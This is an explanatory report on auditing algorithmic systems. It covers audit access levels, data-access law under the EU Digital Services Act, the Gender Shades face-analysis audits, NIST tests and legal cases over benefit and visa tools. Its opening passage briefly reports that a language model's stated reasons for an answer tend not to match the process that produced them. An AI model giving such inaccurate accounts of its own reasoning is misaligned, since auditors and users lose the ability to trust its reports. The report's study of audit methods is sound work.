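Black-box audits are also weak at explaining a model's answers. An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but its stated reasons tend not to match the process that produced it. Even when a black-box audit finds a fault, it gives the developer little guidance on fixing it. Developers can train the model on the failed examples, but this may leave the underlying cause in place.

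White-box access lets auditors calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for failures much more efficient. It may also support claims that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If the auditor's classifiers can't tell the two groups apart from this activity, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers, though a better classifier might find a difference that the others missed.

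The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it, and that an audit that calls for more scrutiny should have more access. The case for disclosure is very strong. A finding of no discrimination is weaker evidence when it rests on 500 test queries than when it rests on a review of the model, its training data and two years of decisions.

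How much white-box access adds depends on what the audit is trying to find out. Casper and colleagues draw on research into many kinds of systems, but they do not compare audits of the same system at different levels of access. Much of their evidence concerns hidden failures in neural networks, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting these networks are still imperfect. Records may be more useful than parameters for a question about discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, relied on patients' records to find the fault in the health-care algorithm.

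### Access, evidence and the burden of proof

Cen and Alur conclude that the least access an auditor should accept is black-box access to the finished model. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. Such access provides evidence about the specific system under audit, exposes few secrets, and lets an auditor try situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test still works after a developer changes the model's design. They agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is sometimes not enough, especially when an auditor needs to know what the developers intended, which much of US law takes into account.

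Cen and Alur also consider it an advantage that an AI system, unlike a human recruiter, can't misreport its preferences to an auditor. That holds only if the auditor and the public receive answers from the same system under the same conditions. A company may treat an auditor's queries differently from ordinary use, so there is reason to check the answers against records of real decisions. Cen and Alur list this possible difference in treatment as a problem for future work.

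To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical test. They express a requirement as a function *g* of the algorithm *f*, which complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. Suppose a regulator allows the bank's approval rates for immigrants and other applicants to differ by at most 5 percentage points. Then

*g(f)* = |approval rate for immigrants − approval rate for others| − 5 points.

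The auditor also has to choose whether to presume that the bank complies or that it doesn't. The evidence must show that the gap exceeds 5 points in the first case, and that it is 5 points or less in the second.

The bank hands over 400 decisions for each group, with approval rates of 52% and 60%. The observed gap is 8 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true gap is above 2.2 points, or with the same confidence that it is below 13.8, but cannot conclude from either bound whether it exceeds 5. On the same evidence, the bank therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

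If the bank hands over 4,000 decisions for each group and the rates stay the same, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points. The auditor can then conclude that the gap is above 6.2 points, which proves a breach under either presumption. A bank presumed compliant therefore has a reason to release as little data as possible, and a bank that must prove its compliance has a reason to release more. Cen and Alur conclude that whoever designs an audit should choose the presumption deliberately, because it determines who has to produce the evidence. They also point out that such a test can reject a presumption of compliance but never confirm it.

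### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object to opening their systems for several reasons. Competitors could exploit a leaked training procedure, which Cen and Alur call arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Anyone who obtained a powerful model's parameters could misuse the model. In the credit example, applicants who learned the scorecard's points could tailor their applications to it. The bank's logs also contain personal financial data that privacy law protects.

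Some laws reinforce these objections. Under California's privacy act, the rules on risk assessments do not require businesses to reveal trade secrets. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

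They also describe arrangements that would let auditors examine a system without taking it away:

- *Remote queries.* The auditor sends an analysis through a secure interface, and the company's computers run it on the real model and return the results. The auditor never receives a copy of the parameters. In one version, the auditor first develops the analysis on a mock model and mock data.
- *Supervised on-site access.* The auditor works with the full model in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
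- *Professional duties.* Contracts and law bind the auditor to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a company's own employees pose. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI developers regularly hire from their competitors. Remote access is the least settled of these arrangements. Some results that look harmless could let someone reconstruct a model's parameters, so the researchers want a process in which a developer can contest individual requests and someone else decides.

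Privacy is often easier to protect, because auditors rarely need to know who the applicants are. The bank could run the auditors' calculations on its logs and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. Or the auditors could run the calculations themselves in a secure room, so that they would not have to trust the bank's staff.

None of these arrangements guarantees that the auditor can publish. A confidentiality agreement that protects the scorecard could also prevent the public from learning about the 45-point penalty. The agreement for the Stanford study of hiring tools reduced this risk by limiting what the vendor could remove.

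### The legal risks of auditing from outside

An external auditor has no contract that permits the work. If scraping or simulated users break a company's terms of service, the company can close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

Computer-misuse laws, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers, carry heavier penalties. In the United States, auditors long feared that breaking a website's terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig and other researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking such terms would not by itself violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year, but did not decide whether breaching a contractual limit on access can violate it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating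 fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough to justify charges. These decisions reduce the risk of prosecution in the United States, but companies can still sue, and other countries have their own laws.

Companies have also retaliated. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Facebook also threatened the German organisation AlgorithmWatch that year, and describes X as especially aggressive in suing researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small organisation may still avoid an audit because it couldn't afford to defend itself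 against a lawsuit.

A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and may also decide what counts as good faith unless someone independent does. Legislators could make the protection more dependable by writing it into law.

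A safe harbour would protect an auditor from penalties but provide no new information. One limited to terms of service might also fail to cover the credit example, because in the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly make false statements to influence an insured bank's lending decision. Outsiders would therefore be unwise to submit invented applications without the bank's agreement or legal authority.

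### Data access under Article 40

Platforms once voluntarily supplied much of the data that outside researchers used. Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that this access has shrunk. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is separate from the yearly audits that these companies must commission under Article 37. There are two routes, which differ in the data they cover and in who decides:

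| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform has its base |
| What they can request | Data that is publicly accessible on the service, in real time where possible | Data that the company holds privately |

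On either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request no more than they need. They must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections, public health or children. Those who want non-public data must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out how researchers apply for non-public data. The regulator normally has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or tell the researchers why it can't. If it approves the application, it also decides whether they receive the data or analyse it in a secure environment. A platform can ask for changes, but its commercial interests may justify stricter security without automatically justifying a refusal.

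Platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to request. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS described these catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September 2026 keynote. Researchers therefore have to guess what data a company records about its users, and then persuade a regulator that they need that specific data.

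Few researchers have applied for vetted access to data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller reported that they had not yet approved any.

One early applicant was a team from two Dutch universities that wanted to study paid political content on TikTok, after concerns about its role in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The material they requested included reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount that they applied on the day the portal opened, and that the Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later for failing five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they worked for universities, because their documents were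 not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had applied before regulators published detailed guidance, and treated the form like a grant application when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They accept that such sensitive data calls for strict safeguards. But the burden favours large institutions, and most journalists and campaigners can't use this route. Successful applicants may also be unable to share the data with anyone who wants to replicate their findings.

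Article 40 covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it would not help with the bank's credit model. But it has begun to cover AI products. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

### The fine against X

The Commission has so far enforced the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, and attributed €40 million of that to failures over researcher access. Marsh and Seiling examined the decision after a US congressional committee published it. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none of them. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees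 worked on the applications, all part-time.

X had also rejected researchers because they were outside the EU or because their projects were not exclusively about the EU. The Commission ruled out both grounds. It also decided that platforms cannot forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that these researchers do not need permission first. In practice, X may still block a scraper until the researcher proves eligibility. Even so, the ruling gives external auditors part of the safe harbour they lack elsewhere.

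In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, speed up its decisions and change its terms on scraping. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, after which an external auditor will check the changes.

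AliExpress made binding commitments on researcher access in June 2025, and in October the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data. TechInformed reported TikTok's reply that it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams, and that relaxing its safeguards would put the Digital Services Act (DSA) in direct tension with EU privacy law. The commitments Meta made in November 2026 concern how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, not researchers' access to data, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

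## The Gender Shades audit and the companies it named

The Gender Shades auditors tested three face-analysis products that any software developer could use, so they needed no special access to the companies. They found that all three products performed far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and they named the companies publicly. A second audit tested the same products 15 months later, providing unusually direct evidence of what an audit can change.

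The Gender Shades project began in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, after she had struggled with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined gender classification, in which software labels a photographed face male or female. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

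The paper lists Timnit Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so the audit was not strictly external for Microsoft. Microsoft's product performed best of the three, though the paper reported its failures as fully as the others'. In 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League announced the release of the products' original responses, which would let other researchers check the figures.

### A test set with enough darker-skinned women

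Existing test photo collections could not have revealed the problem clearly. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin types. Politicians were convenient subjects because their identities are public and governments post their portraits under permissive licences.

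The auditors classified people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and cover many shades of skin. Three people, including both auditors, labelled each portrait on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The auditors inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two categories because the products did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities.

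They ran the test in April and May 2017. The results show the share of each subgroup that each product misclassified:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company could have quoted the last column as evidence that its product was about 90% accurate. Even separate figures for skin type and gender would have been misleading. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those it misclassified were women.

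The subgroups were large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in error rates for Microsoft's product. The test set included about 271 darker-skinned women, for whom the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 16% to 26%, and about 385 lighter-skinned men, on whom the product made no errors.

Poor photographs were a more plausible alternative explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The auditors checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both skin groups. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else. The set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the other two products showed the same pattern.

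The test could not show why the products failed, and none of the companies had described their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

### Private notice, then publication

The auditors tested each company's application programming interface (API), which developers use to send images to a model and receive its answers. Testing the API let the auditors examine the model without interference from an app's other features, while using the product as its maker intended. An error in an API can also affect every app built on it.

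Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed the results in stages. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of the paper that named no companies, and gave them time to respond before a stated publication date. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018 and linked to the full paper, which named all three. Buolamwini and Gebru also published a website and a video, and presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February. Buolamwini included IBM's updated results in the public release.

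*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined this procedure and the companies' reactions to it. The paper proposes "coordinated bias disclosure" as a general method, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately, gives it a set period to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The company can act before the bad publicity, but cannot avoid publication by doing nothing.

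### The re-test of August 2018

All three companies released new versions, IBM 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits on 21 August 2018. They added two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition product, Rekognition, to police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

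The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between a product's worst-served and best-served subgroups, in percentage points:

| Company | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.37% | Not measured | 31.37 |
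| Kairos | Not measured | 22.50% | Not measured | 22.50 |

Microsoft's product had misclassified about 56 darker-skinned women in 2017 and now misclassified about four. These figures exclude faces that a product failed to detect. Each product still made most of its errors on darker-skinned women, but none of the three companies had reduced accuracy for other groups to improve it for them. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

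IBM published an error rate of 3.46% for its own product on darker-skinned women, using a replica of the auditors' test, while the auditors reported 16.97%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers that the product gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

Suppose a product misclassifies 17 of 100 women but is at least 99% confident about only 58 of them, and 2 of those 58 answers are wrong. Its error rate is 17% if all its answers count and 3.4% if only the confident ones do. The lower figure is useful to a developer whose app discards uncertain answers, but it leaves out the 42 women for whom the product had no usable answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's product was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a high cut-off would probably discard more of their faces than anyone else's.

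### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The re-test shows that the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed worse than the named ones in August 2018. It doesn't show whether they had improved more slowly, because nobody had run this test on them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by nearly 19 points by the re-test, more than IBM's did, but if it had been 32%, it would hardly have changed.

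The two companies were also imperfect comparisons. The auditors chose Kairos partly because it had engaged with the first audit, so that audit may have influenced Kairos too.

The fact that the gains were largest for darker-skinned women is weak evidence that the audit caused them. An ordinary upgrade unrelated to the audit would also have helped this group most, because the systems made the most errors on it. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were 0.8% or lower from the start and could hardly improve.

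The companies' own statements are more direct evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and both claimed improvements for the subgroups it had examined. Microsoft also described changes to its training data and testing. Together with the timing, these announcements make it very likely that the audit influenced what IBM and Microsoft worked on, although a company might cite a prominent study to take credit for work it had already planned. The evidence for Face++ is weaker because the company said little, but Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language sources and could have missed statements in Chinese.

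The study cannot isolate the effect of publicity either. All three companies received a private warning as well as public criticism. IBM had updated results ready by the public release, so the prospect of publication may have been enough to start that work. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors together added pressure, since none would want to be the only one left with a poor result. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing these companies with others that auditors had named alone.

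Another possibility is that the companies fitted their products to the test. The auditors had not given any company the portraits, but the paper explained how to assemble the same set from parliamentary websites, and IBM's replica shows that a company could do so. A product trained on those portraits might do well on them and still fail on other people.

These objections leave the size of the audit's effect unknown, but they don't explain away the improvement on the test. The re-test shows that companies could reduce the disparity within months, so it was not an unavoidable result of photographing darker skin. The results for Amazon and Kairos show that commercial competition alone had not removed the disparity from products already on sale.

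### Saving Face and the tasks nobody had audited

A later test with different photographs helps to settle whether the improvement was real. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had not covered. They used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among the same four subgroups, and tested five tasks. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, in percentage points:

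| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On gender, Microsoft's gap was one photograph out of 400, so its improvement extended beyond the parliamentary portraits, at least to photographs of celebrities. Amazon had also updated its product after *Actionable Auditing* named it, and now had almost no gap on this task. That result is only roughly comparable with its 31-point gap in 2018 because the photographs were different. The celebrity photographs also came from a public dataset that any of the companies could have used for training.

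Later tests found disparities on other faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) used photographs of cricketers and found disparities on those from the Global North, ranging from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), Amazon's gender classifier scored 100% on images of women in the "attractive" category and 88.96% on those in the "unattractive" category, a difference that tests of skin type would not measure.

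The gaps on age are much larger than those on gender. Raji and colleagues conclude that external audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because nobody had measured these products' age estimates before the audits, and the gaps may have been even larger then. The lighter-skinned women in the sample were also younger on average than the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of skin type or gender.

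A small gap in accuracy between groups can mean that a product works equally badly for all of them. Clarifai's gaps on age and smiles were smaller than those of the audited companies, but it was right about age only 55% of the time and about smiles 56% of the time.

Raji and colleagues also question whether a better gender classifier is a good outcome. A classifier that is equally accurate for all four subgroups still excludes non-binary people, and face-analysis failures had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. Improving a product can also create new harms. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had exposed, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to the use of their images in face recognition research.

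For these reasons, the researchers argue that such an audit can justify halting a product but not approving one. They were responding to US proposals that would have made results from audits such as Gender Shades a condition for accrediting the technology or lifting a moratorium.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Gender Shades tested software that classifies gender, but people often cited it as evidence that face recognition, which police use to identify people, was inaccurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to measure whether face recognition had similar disparities. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records.

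A face recognition algorithm converts each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system counts the pair as a match. A false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and a false positive occurs when photographs of two different people reach it. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, so a group whose members tend to receive higher scores when compared with one another will have more false positives.

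False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

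Suppose 100,000 impostors from each of two groups try to unlock other people's phones. If the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for the other, the system admits one impostor from the first group and 100 from the second. In a police search, a false positive can lead officers to an innocent person. The Algorithmic Justice League gave its first Gender Shades Justice Award to Robert Williams, whom police arrested in front of family members after a system misidentified him.

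NIST's results support the broader concern that face technology can serve some groups much worse than others. They do not confirm the figures in Gender Shades, because a company can fix its gender classifier without changing how its other software matches faces. Some developers, including the French company Idemia, also supplied algorithms for searching databases whose false positive rates did not detectably differ between groups. Grother and colleagues tested prototypes, which were not necessarily the products on sale, and did not try to determine what caused the differences.

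### From error rates to police sales

Amazon shareholders soon cited the audit when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies including the FBI. Researchers also adapted its approach to new products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, draws on both audits to study gender and skin tone in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

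In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of the companies in the two audits restricted their business with police. Fortune (2020) reports that IBM told Congress it would stop selling face recognition, and that Amazon announced a one-year pause days later. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

The protests best explain the timing. Amazon had known of its product's results since at least January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini published them, and kept selling it to police for more than a year. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business had defended police use before the company suspended it. Pressure had also come from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which reported in 2018 that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress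 with police mugshots. The ACLU tested face matching, which is closer to what police do than what Gender Shades tested.

The audits most likely contributed by making racial disparities in these products a familiar, documented problem before the protests began. Without that evidence, protesters might still have demanded an end to police surveillance. But companies would have had less reason to single out face recognition, though no one can measure how much less.

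Raji and colleagues report that IBM began its withdrawal in September 2019, nine months before the protests, by removing face recognition from its public API. They cite this as a sign that audits had made companies wary. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing*. Such steps stop some developers from using a flawed product, but they also make it harder for outsiders to test one that large customers may still be using.

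Microsoft eventually withdrew gender classification, the feature that the auditors had tested. In 2022 it announced that it was removing classifiers of sensitive attributes from its face-analysis services and that new customers would have to apply for access to face recognition. The Algorithmic Justice League confirms that gender classification was among the features to be removed. The removal went further than the 2018 repair, which had only made the classification more accurate.

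### The commitments in 2026

IBM has made the broadest commitment. The Algorithmic Justice League said in 2023 that the company no longer produced software for recognising or analysing faces.

Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without giving an end date or a reason, the Associated Press reported. The commitment is narrower than the original announcement suggested. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed in an inventory that the FBI was using Rekognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* quotes the company's reply that the pause covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon had announced a pause on "police use" in general on 10 June 2020, and the limit to criminal investigations first appears in archived copies of its terms from 26 June.

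The FBI's stated purpose was to find items such as weapons and nudity in images, which need not involve comparing faces. The agency declined to explain further. Separately, a former employee has accused Amazon in a UK lawsuit of selling the technology to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs differ*. Amazon denies breaking its commitment. The company still sells Rekognition, but it closed two features, for streaming video and bulk image analysis, to new customers on 30 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

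Microsoft restated its position in May 2024 by barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service for face recognition, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*. The ban does not cover police in other countries.

These policies date from 2024 or earlier, and Congress has not passed the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. Some American cities and states have passed their own limits. Elsewhere in the country, a company that voluntarily paused its sales to police can resume them by changing its terms.

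## How audits by different kinds of organisation have changed products, policy and research

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ decided for themselves how to respond to the Gender Shades findings. Other auditors have taken their evidence to judges, regulators and government lawyers, who can force an organisation to act. Some audits have had more influence on research than on the system they examined.

### Six kinds of auditor

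Birhane and colleagues compared the academic studies in their survey with the work of 16 organisations: two news outlets, six civil-society groups, three law firms, three consultancies and two government agencies. They interpreted "impact" broadly, so press coverage of an overlooked harm could count.

| Auditor | Motive | Usual targets | Main methods | Documented effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Accountability, setting standards | Platforms, automated decision systems, datasets | Statistical tests, simulations, interviews | Often unclear; press coverage, occasional reforms |
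| Journalists | Accountability | Technology companies, public services | Reporting, scraping, donated data, statistical tests | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms, new research |
| Civil society | Accountability, advocacy | Surveillance technology, public services, platforms | Interviews, records requests, forensics, campaigns | Court victories, moratoriums, abandoned systems |
| Government agencies | Enforcing rules, setting standards | Data handling, surveillance technology | Document review, tests, interviews | Fines, standards |
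| Law firms | Compliance for clients, or accountability for people harmed | Public services, platforms, employers | Legal research, document review, testimony | Reforms, abandoned systems, disclosure of secret contracts |
| Consultancies | Compliance, lower legal and reputational risk | Clients' scoring systems, hiring tools and platforms | Assessment frameworks, document review | Some influence on policy; otherwise unclear |

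The survey found that audits by journalists had the clearest effects, followed by audits by civil society groups. It attributes this partly to what auditors do before and after the measurement. Journalists often start from a tip, and campaigners usually act for people whom a system has harmed, so both begin with someone who wants a specific change. They then publicise the result or take it to court. Academics concentrate on measurement and rarely demand a specific change. Some of the survey's examples of academic influence are tentative. For instance, it suggests only that a study of instant-loan apps in India may have contributed to Google's tighter limits on the data such apps can access.

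The law-firm row is misleading, because all of its documented effects come from Foxglove, a British non-profit that sues governments and technology companies. The other two firms sell compliance advice, and one markets its work as "privileged and confidential". If Foxglove were counted as civil society, the row would be almost empty. The commercial firms may still have effects that go unrecorded, since a consultant who persuades a client to cancel a harmful product before launch may leave no public trace, whereas a campaign group has good reason to publicise its successes.

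The choice of examples also favours journalism. Even if 5% of audits led to a change regardless of who conducted them, comparing a newsroom's most famous investigations with every audit paper from a set of conferences would still make journalists look more effective. Birhane and colleagues picked prominent organisations and had no comparison group of similar, unaudited systems. Their academic sample also ended in 2022, which left the latest papers little time to have an effect. The survey therefore shows that journalists and campaigners can bring about major changes, but not how often they do so or whether academics would achieve less with the same evidence.

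### A court order over disability benefits in Idaho

In 2011 Idaho's health department cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho filed a lawsuit in January 2012. The original complaint, which Courthouse News quotes, alleged cuts of up to 42% without explanation. The department called the reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's page about the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

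The plaintiffs in an ACLU lawsuit over Idaho's Medicaid cuts won protection before anyone had established whether the state's formula worked. The letters announcing the cuts did not explain them, so recipients could not challenge them effectively. In 2014 federal judge B. Lynn Winmill extended an injunction to everyone in the programme and restored about $16 million in assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014).

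The lawsuit also gave the plaintiffs access that few external auditors have. The department had to disclose its formula, and its staff had to answer questions about it under oath. The software turned out to be simple. An assessor recorded how much help a person needed with activities such as eating and dressing, and the software added or subtracted a fixed sum for each answer. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

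The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows that the tool was built on poor data. The department started with 3,512 participants' records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and after further losses could use only 733 to build the tool. One of the faulty records listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool would give up to 10% or 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked how many people this affected. When staff still reviewed budgets individually, 62% of the budgets they reviewed were raised. People with the strongest cases were probably the ones who sought a review, so that figure does not mean that 62% of all budgets were too low.

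The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill pointed out that hundreds of budgets could still be inadequate even if the average participant had enough. He ruled in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

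The parties then settled, and the department promised a new tool, aiming for 2019. Until then it could keep using the old one, but participants could revert to their previous budgets if those were higher. The department missed that goal and a later court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a replacement whose publisher refused to release the user's manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that setting budgets while hiding the manual would be unconstitutional, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

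In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) required the department to pay for a year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers, but acknowledged that it had made serious efforts to comply. The lawsuit had restored people's budgets within a few years, but in November 2025, almost 14 years after it was filed, the ACLU of Idaho reported that there was still no fair replacement for the tool.

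### A visa tool withdrawn before a hearing

From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Caseworkers had to spend more time on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. Applicants of certain nationalities received a red rating automatically. Officials approved about 99.5% of green applications and 48.6% of red ones, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

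A nationality could become stuck on the list. The Home Office added nationalities with many "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as violations such as overstaying. At those approval rates, 1,000 green applications would lead to about 5 refusals and 1,000 red ones to about 514. A listed nationality would therefore accumulate refusals that helped keep it on the list, even if its applicants were no more likely than others to break the rules.

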